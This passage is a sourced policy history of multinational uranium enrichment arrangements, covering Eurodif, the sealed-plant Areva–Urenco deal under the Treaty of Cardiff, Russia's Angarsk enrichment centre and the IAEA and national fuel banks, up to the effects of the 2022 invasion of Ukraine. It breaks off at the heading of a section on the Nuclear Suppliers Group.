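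Iran cites this history as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and uses it to argue for making its own fuel. The accusation is weakened by the fact that Iran broke off the contract first, when France was not refusing it anything, and had no power reactor running when it later changed its mind. But Iran's argument does not depend on French bad faith. The plant and the money Iran had lent were both in France, and Iran's shares gave it no way to get uranium once the French government objected. The IAEA experts credited Eurodif with giving its European partners "irrevocable security of supply", but those partners also depended on French consent, and part of their security came from staying on good terms with France.

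### A licence to use centrifuges

By 2000 France needed a replacement for diffusion. Electricity made up about 60% of the cost of enrichment at Tricastin, where three of the four reactors next to the plant were used only to power it. French scientists had spent years on laser enrichment, but in July 2000 a panel of independent experts concluded that it would not be competitive in time. Centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does, but France had never had them. Remiller (2005), in *Coopération dans le domaine de la technologie de la centrifugation*, a report to the National Assembly, explained that France had seen no benefit in joining Urenco in the late 1960s because it was ahead in diffusion, then the more mature technology.

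Areva, the largely state-owned company that controlled Eurodif, agreed in November 2003 to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the subsidiary of its competitor Urenco that designs and makes centrifuges. The European Commission's *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004) cleared the joint venture in October 2004. Areva and Urenco would share a centrifuge manufacturer but continue competing to sell enrichment.

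Although Areva bought half of ETC, the centrifuge manufacturer, it received only a licence to use the technology, and ETC remained the sole owner, as Pintat (2005) told the French Senate in *Coopération dans le domaine de la technologie de la centrifugation*. ETC would make the centrifuges in Germany and the Netherlands for assembly at Tricastin. The centrifuges accounted for more than half of the roughly €3 billion that Areva planned to spend on the new plant, and Areva would also pay a royalty based on their capacity. Such a plant is called sealed, or a "black box", because the operator runs the machines without access to their design or manufacture.

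### The Treaty of Cardiff

The Treaty of Almelo barred any transfer of centrifuge technology to France without a new agreement between governments. France could have joined that treaty, but the terms would have needed extensive revision. France and the three Almelo governments instead signed a separate treaty at Cardiff in July 2005, which the UK Government published as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

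The treaty sets up a Quadripartite Committee, which decides unanimously, like Urenco's Joint Committee, but supervises only ETC. It decides on secrecy, changes in the control of ETC, the sites of ETC's factories and any transfer of centrifuge technology outside the four countries. France therefore gained a veto over where the machines may go, but not over who may buy Urenco's enriched uranium, because the treaty gives the committee no power over those sales.

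Article VII.2 requires the governments to ensure that no present or future shareholder of ETC has access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The rule covers Urenco, Areva and indirect shareholders. The treaty's definition of classified information includes whatever is built into the equipment, so a centrifuge counts as classified, just as a drawing of one does.

To see anything classified confidential or above, each person must have clearance from a national agency and a need to know, and must be a citizen of one of the four countries unless the committee agrees otherwise. French citizens can qualify, and Remiller expected the French agency to manage clearances for those working on the project. Glaser wrote in 2009 that only the Urenco countries had access to the technology. The treaty does not reserve access for them, so he was presumably describing how ETC worked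 in practice.

France also had to promise that its centrifuge plants would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs and would stay under IAEA safeguards. The Almelo treaty required governments to offer commercial centrifuge research to the joint company first. They must now offer it first to ETC, and so must Areva and Urenco. In return, the treaty protects Areva's right to buy as many centrifuges as it certifies that it needs, whereas Eurodif's partners had a claim on uranium from one plant. ETC also may not discriminate between customers in the four countries.

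The treaty runs for thirty years and then renews automatically every ten years. A government that leaves remains bound by the rules on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy until the parties make other arrangements, so leaving does not free it to copy the machines.

### What the operator sees

The casing of a centrifuge hides the rotor, the bearings and the parts that guide the gas. The supplier assembles the machines at the plant, and Glaser explains that they need no maintenance, so the operator has no routine reason to open one. Staff who opened one anyway would learn part of the design, but not the manufacturing methods and tolerances, which Glaser considers the key to making advanced machines that run reliably.

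The operator can easily work out, without opening anything, how fast the rotors spin, how much gas each machine takes in, how well it separates the isotopes and how much uranium it holds. The suppliers regard this information as proprietary. The operator also sees most of the principles behind the cascade, and its staff gradually become skilled at running a modern plant. Areva's licence also obliges ETC to provide the information and know-how needed to design, build and operate the plant. On the IAEA experts' scale of access to technology, a sealed plant gives its operator operational know-how, while Eurodif's foreign partners had none.

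Glaser adds that Urenco's own plants in Europe have in many respects been sealed since ETC was formed, because the company that runs the centrifuges no longer makes them.

Sealed plants have not been seriously tested as a safeguard against copying. When Glaser wrote, the suppliers had provided them only to France, the United States and China, which bought small ones from Russia. All three already had nuclear weapons, so none needed to copy a centrifuge to get a bomb. Glaser doubted that the suppliers would sell to a partner they did not already know well, since much of their intellectual property would be at risk. Export rules that the supplier states adopted in 2011 nevertheless favour sealed plants for new buyers.

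### Plants in the United States

The United States received Urenco's centrifuges under a treaty it signed with the three Almelo governments in Washington in 1992. The treaty set the terms for bringing the secret technology into the country and controlled what information could flow back. It still governs the plant at Eunice. Urenco owns that plant, so the seal there keeps the technology from the host country more than from the operator.

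A second treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, added France and covered further plants that Urenco or Areva might build. Areva had applied to build one in Idaho but never built it. The treaty took effect on 31 January 2012, according to the Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (2011).

*Vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van installaties voor de verrijking van uranium* (Tractatenblad, 2011) distinguishes ETC's own centrifuge technology from "operations technology", which belongs to the operator and includes what the operator learns from building and running a plant. Both may enter the United States only for peaceful use. Technology that came from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may go back only to those three countries, and technology that came from France only to France.

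The American government has some access to classified information, which goes first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses the plants and must protect the information at least as strictly as the Europeans do. American law can also keep information from the supplier, because some of the data that a plant generates is Restricted Data, an American category of nuclear secrets. The European governments and companies may see such data under an agreed procedure, but if consultations show that it is new, ETC, Urenco and Areva do not receive it, even though ETC made the machines that produced it.

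### Which partners each model suits

The IAEA experts thought Eurodif had more potential than Urenco as a model for non-proliferation, because the host kept the management, the operation and the technology. They expected it to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel on good terms and had little interest in running the plant or acquiring its technology. They preferred the Eurodif model where most partners lacked know-how, and thought the Urenco model suited partners that had little left to learn from a joint plant.

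They also warned that Eurodif's partners could not judge a change of technology for themselves. When diffusion became obsolete, the foreign shareholders could take part in a broad decision to replace it, but they had no access to a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to rely on a confidential French one. The experts thought that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable. Urenco's founders could compare three working designs before choosing between them.

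Of Eurodif's partners Iran, Belgium, Italy and Spain, only Iran is on the experts' 2005 list of countries with enrichment plants. Eurodif had little to do with why the other three are not, since they seem unlikely to have built their own plants anyway. A diffusion plant makes sense only on a very large scale, and Italy could not even use the output it had ordered. Belgium and Italy did want the Eurodif plant on their own soil, which would have brought them construction work and put them closer to the barriers. But that fell short of planning a national enrichment industry, and the experts mention no such plan that any of the three gave up for Eurodif.

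Iran later enriched uranium using centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. It cannot have got this technology from Eurodif, because France had no centrifuges at the time. France kept its barrier technology from its partners, but part-ownership of a foreign plant did not stop Iran from wanting its own. Iran is only one case, however, and a revolution had overthrown the government that invested in Eurodif.

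France itself is a better test, because it had an enrichment industry and could have tried to develop centrifuges. Remiller told the National Assembly that working with Urenco was the more economically rational choice. France accepted machines it may not copy, but it got half of the manufacturer and a veto over where the technology goes, which were much better terms than it had given Iran or Italy. It also already had nuclear weapons, so it was not giving up a route to the bomb.

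## The international enrichment centre at Angarsk

In 2007 Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia. States that buy shares in it get assured enrichment services, but Russia keeps the technology to itself. The arrangement is similar to Eurodif, whose foreign partners paid for part of a plant that they could not run, except that the Centre's foreign shareholders pay very little and own no part of a plant.

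The idea for the centre began with a Russian offer to Iran. In November 2005 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, went to Tehran to propose joint ownership of an enrichment venture in Russia. According to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Iran would have supplied a uranium compound for Russian plants to convert and enrich into fuel for Iranian power stations. Days before the two sides were to discuss the offer in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart its own enrichment work.

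On 25 January 2006 President Vladimir Putin presented a much broader version to a summit of former Soviet states in St Petersburg. He proposed a network of international centres for enrichment, spent fuel, training and research, open to all on equal terms, with Angarsk as the pilot.

### A company without a plant

Russia and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement in May 2007. The fullest account of what followed is by Anton Khlopkov, director of a Moscow research centre, in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011), a volume from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. A new state needs the approval of every existing member. It makes agreements with the founding governments, usually by exchanging diplomatic notes, and names a company to buy shares from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The centre has four members:

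| Member | Shareholder | Share | How it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Rosatom | 70% | Founder, with 90% at first |
| Kazakhstan | Kazatomprom | 10% | Co-founder in 2007 |
| Ukraine | Nuclear Fuel, a state concern | 10% | Bought shares from Rosatom in October 2010 |
| Armenia | Armenian Nuclear Power Plant | 10% | Agreed terms with Russia in February 2008 and bought its shares after Ukraine |

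Russia intends to keep at least 50% plus one share. Shareholders receive dividends and can buy enriched uranium, or pay to have their own enriched, in proportion to their stake. The Angarsk plant reserved 600,000 SWU a year for the centre, so a 10% stake carries a claim to 60,000 SWU a year, a little over half of what one large reactor needs. A member can ask for more if others leave their quotas unused.

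The centre places orders with the existing Russian plant at Angarsk and has no centrifuges of its own. Specialists from the other member states have no access to the enrichment technology. Rosatom chose Angarsk partly because the plant had spare capacity and was the only one of Russia's four enrichment plants in a town open to outsiders. Staff at Angarsk told American visitors that the plant had never made highly enriched uranium, but Khlopkov writes that it once did so for weapons.

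Early plans gave the shareholders a larger role. In *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply*, Ruchkin (2007) expected that the shareholders might later pay for new cascades. Khlopkov wrote that the centre might buy up to a quarter of the plant. Neither seems to have happened. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, updated in October 2026, describes the centre as arranging access to capacity at Russian enterprises without operating a plant of its own. It still lists Angarsk's capacity as 2.6 million SWU a year, which Rosatom had planned to raise to 4.2 million by 2015.

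The centre's shares were cheap because it did not have to build anything. Its capital was 26 million rubles, about $1 million, so a 10% stake cost 2.6 million rubles. In August 2009, officials of Tenex, Rosatom's export company, told American diplomats that Russia saw the centre as "a political, rather than a commercial endeavor", according to the diplomats' report in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

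Each member has a seat on the board. The governments also have equal numbers of seats on a joint commission that discusses how the agreement is working and tries to settle disputes, and the IAEA is an observer. But Rosatom holds most of the shares, and the Russian government decides what leaves the country. The smaller members' clearest power is their veto over new members. Kazakhstan approved Ukraine's entry ten months after Russia did. The Tenex officials had expected a delay and attributed it to slow paperwork.

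### Ukraine's ten percent

Ukraine was the only foreign shareholder that needed a lot of enriched uranium. Kazakhstan had no power reactors and Armenia had one, while Ukraine had 15 and bought most of their fuel from TVEL, Rosatom's fuel company.

Ukraine signed a memorandum on joining the centre in June 2007. Its cabinet approved a draft agreement in November 2008, Russia approved it in February 2009 and Kazakhstan followed in December, according to the Kyiv Post. Ukraine's Nuclear Fuel then paid Rosatom 2.6 million rubles (less than $100,000) for shares in the centre and formally took ownership of them on 5 October 2010, more than three years after the memorandum. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010) records that the purchase reduced Rosatom's holding from 90% to 80%.

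Ukraine still needed a contract to get uranium enriched. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* describes one under which Ukraine would supply natural uranium, the centre would have it enriched, and TVEL would make it into fuel assemblies and ship them to Ukraine. The first shipment was due before the end of 2012. Ukraine had previously paid for enrichment as part of the price of finished fuel, and it hoped to get a better price by buying enrichment separately as a shareholder.

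The contract did little to make Ukraine less dependent on Russia. It gave Ukraine a more itemised bill, but Rosatom's companies still enriched the uranium and made the fuel. The quantities were also small. Even the full 600,000 SWU reserved for the centre would have refuelled only five or six large reactors.

The arrangement survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies* reports an interview, apparently from 2017, in which the centre's director, Gleb Yefremov, said the founding agreement had just been renewed for ten years. Ukraine was about to sign a three-year supply agreement, with the amounts set annually. Yefremov attributed the short term to "inexplicable" uranium prices and did not mention the war in eastern Ukraine.

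Little public information exists on how much uranium the centre has delivered. Its first delivery, in December 2008, went to an unnamed customer under a pilot contract that tested the arrangements for customs, shipping and insurance. In February 2011 the pilot was still its only delivery contract. Tenex officials had expected the centre to support itself with orders for 500,000 to 600,000 SWU a year. The contracts with Ukraine show that it later had at least one regular customer, but they don't show that its orders came near that level.

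### Kazakhstan's other enrichment venture

Kazakhstan also had a stake in a commercial company with a very similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, which Kazatomprom and its Russian partner set up in 2006 as equal owners. The company considered adding capacity at Angarsk but shelved the plan in 2010 and relied instead on the much larger Russian plant at Novouralsk. It owned a quarter of that plant plus one share, which gave Kazakhstan an indirect stake in working centrifuges. The international centre has never given its members such a stake.

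In 2020 Kazatomprom sold all but one share of its half of the company to TVEL for 6.25 billion rubles, about $100 million. World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale* explains that the remaining share preserved Kazatomprom's guaranteed access to Russian enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* points out that Kazakhstan stayed in the international centre.

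Kazatomprom received about 2,400 times as many rubles for its 50% stake in the commercial company as it had paid for its 10% stake in the international centre. Inflation explains a little of the difference, but most of it is because the commercial company owned part of a plant. Kazatomprom could sell nearly all of its stake in that company without losing access to enrichment. The right to buy enrichment apparently mattered more to a customer than the size of its shareholding, and Russia could grant that right to a holder of one share or of 10%.

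### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine has never owned a share of Urenco, but it uses uranium enriched by the company. It stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Westinghouse's Swedish company became its only supplier of fuel assemblies, with Urenco providing the enriched uranium, according to *Urenco signs long-term fuel deal with Energoatom* (2023). Urenco's November 2023 contract with Ukraine's nuclear operator runs to 2035 and can be extended to 2043, World Nuclear News reports in *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine*. In June 2026 the British government confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee for two more years of these supplies, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) announced.

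On 5 February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Angarsk centre. They last fifty years, according to BlackSeaNews' database entry *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*. In August 2025 Ukraine imposed a broader package of sanctions on Rosatom. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukraine imposes sanctions against Rosatom and its global infrastructure* (2025) gives Rosatom's exports of enriched uranium as one reason.

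Ukraine has therefore sanctioned a company in which its own state concern bought a 10% stake. Neither government seems to have announced a sale or a formal withdrawal, and in October 2026 the World Nuclear Association found that the centre's website still listed Ukraine as a member. Ukraine's quota may still formally exist, but it is of no practical use. If the renewal Yefremov described was for ten years from 2017, the founding agreement comes up for renewal again in 2027.

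No state has joined since Armenia. Russia had approached South Korea, Japan, China, South Africa and several European countries by 2008, and in 2011 Khlopkov reported talks with Jordan, Mongolia and Vietnam. Uzbekistan declined, saying that it had its own view of the matter. Russia also offered India a stake, but later required members to be party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which excluded India. The Tenex officials had wanted to add a partner from outside the former Soviet Union soon, so that the centre would not look purely post-Soviet, but all four members are former Soviet republics.

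Part of the reason may be that a share in the centre added little. A country with Russian-built reactors could already buy Russian enrichment as part of its fuel supply, and a country with good relations elsewhere could buy from Urenco or France. The centre would be most useful to a state that trusted Russia but expected other suppliers to refuse it. Iran came closest to that description, but it wanted its own enrichment plant.

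### Whether members have to give up enrichment

Accounts of the centre differ on whether its members must renounce enrichment at home. Loukianova wrote in 2008 that its charter required this. Khlopkov, writing later and with help from Rosatom and the centre, says that the founding agreement places no limit on members' own programmes. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* gives the same account as Khlopkov. Russia described the centre in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007) as "oriented chiefly to" states that are not developing enrichment, and the word "chiefly" suggests that this was not a strict condition.

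Russia probably planned stricter membership terms at first. The original concept, as summarised by Loukianova (2008) in *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, limited membership to countries that did not plan to develop sensitive technology. Ruchkin listed discouraging members from enriching uranium among the centre's main aims. Yudin, in his introduction to the 2011 volume, explains that schemes of this kind became less strict because discussions between supplier states and their customers had shown that only voluntary arrangements could make progress, and that customers would not sign away their right to enrich.

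A member could still promise on its own not to enrich uranium. Ukraine had considered building an enrichment industry, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine may set up JV to enrich uranium on Russian territory* later reported, apparently citing the energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, that the country had undertaken not to convert or enrich uranium at home. This is the best evidence that the centre's members held back from enrichment. But it is weak evidence that the centre influenced them, because Ukraine depended on Russia for much more than this small quota and may have had other reasons to make the promise.

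### One host

Russia's case for the centre is strongest for a country with one or two reactors. Such a country has no economic reason to build an enrichment plant, and for less than $100,000 it gets a claim on an existing one, backed by an agreement between governments. The 60,000 SWU should cover Armenia's only reactor, which is less than half the size of a standard large one. The centrifuges stay in Russia, which already has nuclear weapons, so the centre does not add to the number of countries able to enrich uranium. No member is known to have learned the technology through it. Khlopkov also thought the centre could be a prototype for regional centres in the Middle East and South-East Asia.

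He counted greater openness as another benefit, because Angarsk was the first Russian enrichment plant on the list of sites that the IAEA may inspect. But Rosatom told the American diplomats that the IAEA did not consider the plant "safeguards friendly" and that inspecting it would be "a big waste of money". Inspections would start with the stored uranium, including a reserve of low-enriched uranium that Russia keeps at Angarsk for the IAEA.

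The main objection to the centre is that Russia controls every stage of supply. It owns the plant and most of the shares, the company operates under Russian law, and uranium can leave only with Russian export licences. Yudin reports that some customer states saw multinational schemes in general as an attempt by suppliers to form a "cartel". Ruchkin counted the Russian government's help with licences as one of the centre's assurances, but the government could also withhold them. World Nuclear News' *Russia 'ready to keep supplying enriched uranium to USA'* recounts that after the United States passed a law against imports of Russian uranium, Russia banned exports of enriched uranium to the United States except under one-off licences. The United States was not a member of the centre and had acted first, but the episode shows that Russia is willing to use its licences in a political dispute.

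Russia told the IAEA that members would receive their services "whatever the turn of events". It is not known to have refused any member a delivery, and Ukraine itself stopped buying. But Russia's promise was worth little to Ukraine after Russia invaded. Because the shares were cheap, Ukraine had less than $100,000 at risk in the company, whereas France could freeze a billion dollars of Iran's money.

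Members would depend less on Russia if some of the centrifuges were in another country. Russia has built an enrichment plant in China, so this is technically possible. But it would give another country an enrichment plant, and the centre was meant to make additional ones unnecessary.

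## Fuel banks and guarantees of supply

Eurodif's foreign partners and the members of the Angarsk centre needed the host government's consent to get their uranium. Fuel banks address the risk that a government will refuse, without requiring the buyer to own a stake in an enrichment venture. A fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, or a promise to supply it, for states whose normal supply stops for political reasons.

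Fuel banks are based on INFCE's argument that a buyer sure of its fuel has less reason to build a plant. The guarantee has to hold when the buyer has fallen out with its supplier, since an ordinary contract is enough at other times. It need not cover every refusal, and the schemes exclude cases where a supplier stops deliveries because the buyer has not paid or has broken its non-proliferation commitments.

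In 2005, IAEA experts listed the reasons, apart from weapons, why a state might want to enrich its own uranium: a wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, bad experiences with them, prestige, industrial spin-offs, and an expectation of producing more cheaply than existing plants. The experts thought an outside guarantee would address the worries about suppliers, and that other inducements, not necessarily nuclear ones, might address the desire for prestige. Even a fuel bank that worked perfectly would therefore leave some states with reasons to build their own enrichment plants.

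### Three reserves and a promise

All three existing reserves hold their enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which keeps for a long time, is easy to transport and suits almost any buyer. It is also the most convenient form for anyone who wants to enrich the uranium further. Finished fuel assemblies are the form closest to use, but manufacturers tailor them to one reactor core. Uranium oxide powder degrades, while pellets are stable but have a design that also depends on the reactor.

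The IAEA's own bank began with a $50 million offer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, in September 2006. Member states had to add $100 million, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 governments, had to approve the plan within two years. This took four years, and NTI extended its deadline three times. According to Zoryana Vovchok's chapter in Yudin's volume, the United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

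The Board approved the bank in December 2010, but the uranium did not arrive until 2019. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes the two deliveries to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The French company Orano sent 32 cylinders by truck, ship and train, which took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom supplied another 28, containing Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. The original $150 million should cover the bank's costs until 2036.

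Russia had its reserve ready much sooner, because it already had the uranium and paid for everything itself. It finished stocking 120 tonnes at Angarsk in November 2010, and its agreement with the IAEA took effect early in 2011. The IAEA valued the stock at about $250 million in March 2010. By the opening that December, it was worth more than $300 million, according to the IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*. Storage costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Russia owns the uranium until the IAEA receives it at the port of St Petersburg. The IAEA then passes it to the buyer immediately to limit the agency's liability for accidents. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice.

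The American reserve came from 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which the United States set aside in 2005 to dilute to reactor grade. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011), this would yield about 290 tonnes, of which 60 would pay for the work and 230 would form the reserve. American reactor operators may also use the reserve, but a foreign operator has to apply through an American supplier, which needs an export licence, and the State Department must agree to the sale. The reserve apparently still exists, since Class Weekly's *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program* lists an application form valid until August 2027.

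Under Britain's scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, a supplier state, a buyer state and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary enrichment contract, and the supplier's government promises not to interrupt that contract. The scheme holds no uranium. The IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance* also describes a stand-by version, in which a second supplier takes over if the first stops supplying for political reasons. The IAEA's Board approved the scheme in March 2011 by 26 votes to none. AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011) lists eight abstentions, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa.

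| Scheme | Stock | Owner and place | Who pays | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | 90 tonnes | IAEA, in Kazakhstan | NTI and government donors, with Kazakhstan as host | 2019 |
| Russian reserve | 120 tonnes | Russia, at Angarsk | Russia | 2011 |
| American reserve | About 230 tonnes | United States | United States, partly in uranium | 2011 |
| British assurance | None | Not applicable | No added cost | 2011 |

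The British promise has large exceptions. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), the supplier's government may suspend the export licence if its international obligations or its own published export standards require it. The model does not stop the government from changing those standards. The agreement also lasts at most three years, which is short for a reactor that may run for decades.

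### Getting uranium out of the IAEA bank

A country that loses its supplier of enriched uranium can apply to the IAEA. It has to show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant, and it must be unable to get enriched uranium on the market, from another government or by other means. The IAEA's published criteria do not include price, so a country that could still buy elsewhere at a much higher price would probably not qualify.

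The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's latest safeguards report must have concluded that the country has not diverted any declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country. Horner notes in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the first requirement excludes India, which has opened only some of its facilities to inspection. India still voted for the bank and said it would like to be a supplier.

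The Director General decides whether the country meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The country then signs a supply agreement and, before any uranium leaves the bank, pays the full cost of replacing it. If the disruption has driven up uranium prices, the country pays the higher price. Buyers from the Russian reserve pay the average spot price instead.

The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. The IAEA has transit agreements with Russia and China, so a country in a dispute with one of them might have to ask for the route through the other. Under the supply agreement, the recipient country may use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

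At this stage the country still has no fuel, because another plant must convert the hexafluoride to oxide, press it into pellets and build assemblies that fit the reactor. The bank does not provide this service, which is a serious gap if the supplier that cut the country off also made its assemblies. Ruchkin reports that some potential customers had asked for guarantees on finished fuel, and that a 2007 report by the IAEA's Director General took up the idea. The British proposal mentions fuel fabrication as a possible extension, but none of the four schemes covers it.

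### Compared with one reactor

The IAEA bank's 90 tonnes would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, or refuel it three times. That is about three years of operation, enough for a country with few reactors to find another supplier but far too little for a country with many.

Officials use different ratios to convert the other reserves into reactor loads. The American government equates its 230 tonnes with about six reloads, or 38 tonnes each, while the IAEA's figure implies 30 tonnes each. The head of Rosatom said in 2007 that the Russian reserve would provide two full loads, but at the IAEA's ratio its 120 tonnes would provide one and a third. Differences in enrichment, and in whether the weight includes the fluorine, may explain some of the discrepancy. At the IAEA's ratio, the three reserves together would refuel about fifteen large reactors once.

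### No promise to give up enrichment

Recipients do not have to renounce enrichment, although several early proposals required it. The United States offered its reserve in 2006 to states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and a joint proposal by six supplier states had a similar condition. Ruchkin says NTI's offer did too, but Vovchok's account mentions only the money and the Board's approval.

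Potential customers objected to giving up enrichment, as they had with the early plans for the Angarsk centre. Even those with no present use for enrichment might need it later, and they saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a delicate balance that already favoured the nuclear-armed states. The Board therefore approved a plan in 2010 under which a right to uranium from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. In its 2011 notice, the United States asked for "good nonproliferation credentials" and did not mention giving up enrichment.

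The votes suggest that this change in wording made the bank easier to accept, though it was not the only reason. The Board approved the Russian reserve in 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. The IAEA bank passed a year later by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. Horner also credits American lobbying, more time for discussion and changes in the Board's membership. The Russian reserve did not require renunciation either, so some of the governments that opposed it were evidently still suspicious of where such schemes would lead.

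The supplier states had hoped to exchange secure fuel for a promise not to enrich. That condition was dropped, so the scheme offers every eligible state a secure supply of fuel, in the hope that some will choose not to build enrichment plants. A state can therefore draw on the bank while it works on its own plant.

### Who can still block a delivery

Before any of these schemes existed, the IAEA experts doubted that a guarantee could be kept free of politics. One difficulty was that governments often sell nuclear material with "prior consent rights", which require the buyer to get the supplier's permission before passing it on or reprocessing it. If these rights applied to uranium in a bank, the government that the buyer feared could still block its release. The experts thought suppliers would have to give up these rights over uranium provided through the IAEA, but did not expect them to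 do so readily.

The IAEA bank reduces this problem because the IAEA owns the uranium and gives or refuses the later consents itself. Under the British model, the supplier gives or refuses those consents, and the supplier's government can demand the uranium back if it suspends the licence under the agreement.

Location was another difficulty. The experts discussed a "virtual" bank, in which supplier countries would promise uranium from their own stocks, and noted that it would be held "in precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the buyers. The same objection applies to the reserves in Russia and the United States. Russia has agreed to issue export licences whenever the Director General calls for uranium. If it refuses, the agreement provides only for consultations with the IAEA. Kazakhstan was a better host in this respect because it has no enrichment plant, but trains from Ulba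 still have to cross a neighbour's territory.

The experts also warned that an IAEA guarantee would mean dealing with the 35 governments on its Board "instead of one or a few". The Board has since set the criteria in advance and left individual decisions to the Director General, for both the Russian reserve and the IAEA bank. Anton Khlopkov, in Yudin's volume, considers this a key part of the Russian scheme, because the Board might include the states that had cut the buyer off. Those states still have some influence, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue there. Members who want to stop a delivery therefore have a reason to raise an issue or keep one open.

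### A reserve that nobody has used

The Ulba plant says no country has requested uranium from the IAEA fuel bank since it opened in December 2019 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). There is no public record of a withdrawal from the Russian or American reserve either.

Supporters can point out that the IAEA's fuel bank, which the agency described as "designed to be used rarely", may be useful even if no country draws on it. A supplier gains less by cutting off a country that can turn to the IAEA, so the reserve may discourage cutoffs. This is most plausible for a country with one or two reactors, since 90 tonnes would keep one of them running while the dispute lasted.

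Sceptics think the market had already dealt with the supply problem. When the experts reported in 2005, several companies were competing to sell enrichment, and capacity exceeded demand. The experts remarked that the industry would already have created a fuel bank if one could make the business more efficient. They thought a bank would be a way to share costs.

The lack of withdrawals cannot settle whether fuel banks deter cut-offs, because the release criteria almost guarantee that withdrawals will not happen. A country can draw on the IAEA bank only when it cannot buy enriched uranium anywhere else, so the bank stays full as long as any supplier is willing to sell. Evidence of deterrence would have to be a case in which a supplier threatened a cut-off and then backed down because of a reserve. No such case is known, so the sceptics' account is more likely so far. But the IAEA bank cost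 only $150 million, less than the value of the uranium in the Russian reserve, so it would not have to prevent many crises to be worth the money.

### Russian supply after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested reliance on foreign enrichment much harder than anything since the fuel banks opened. The banks' designers had feared that a supplier would cut off a buyer, but after the invasion the pressure came mostly from buyers who decided to stop dealing with Russia, the largest supplier.

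Ukraine changed suppliers without, as far as is known, drawing on any fuel reserve. The United States passed a ban on imports of Russian low-enriched uranium in May 2024. According to the World Nuclear Association's *US Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the ban took effect that August and lasts until the end of 2040, with waivers for limited imports until 1 January 2028. Russia responded by restricting uranium exports to the United States.

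The waivers suggest that even a rich country with an enrichment plant on its soil and 230 tonnes in reserve found it hard to replace Russian supply quickly. Sobalvarro (2025) looked to more production at the American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio and further cooperation with Canada, France, Japan and Britain. New plants need investors, however, and the EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) found that investors feared they might not recover their money if Russian enrichment returned after the war.

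The existing fuel banks could do little about this. A government that has banned its main supplier would find it hard to argue that it cannot obtain uranium, and the stocks are too small to replace years of Russian deliveries. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced $2.7 billion over ten years for domestic enrichment, partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. The sum is eighteen times what donors pledged for the IAEA bank.

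Ukraine and the United States both lost confidence in Russia, but Ukraine moved to another foreign supplier while the United States paid for more capacity of its own. A country with one or two reactors would normally have to switch suppliers, as Ukraine did. An American official told Horner in 2010 that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out". Three reloads could supply such a country while it changes suppliers, provided that somebody else can make the fuel assemblies.

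## The 2011 export rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology

The designers of fuel banks hoped that fewer states would want their own enrichment plants. Governments that have the technology also limit when and to whom they will sell such plants. They rewrote their common rules in 2011, after seven years of argument. The rules cover both enrichment and reprocessing, and they steer buyers of enrichment technology toward sealed plants.

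### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

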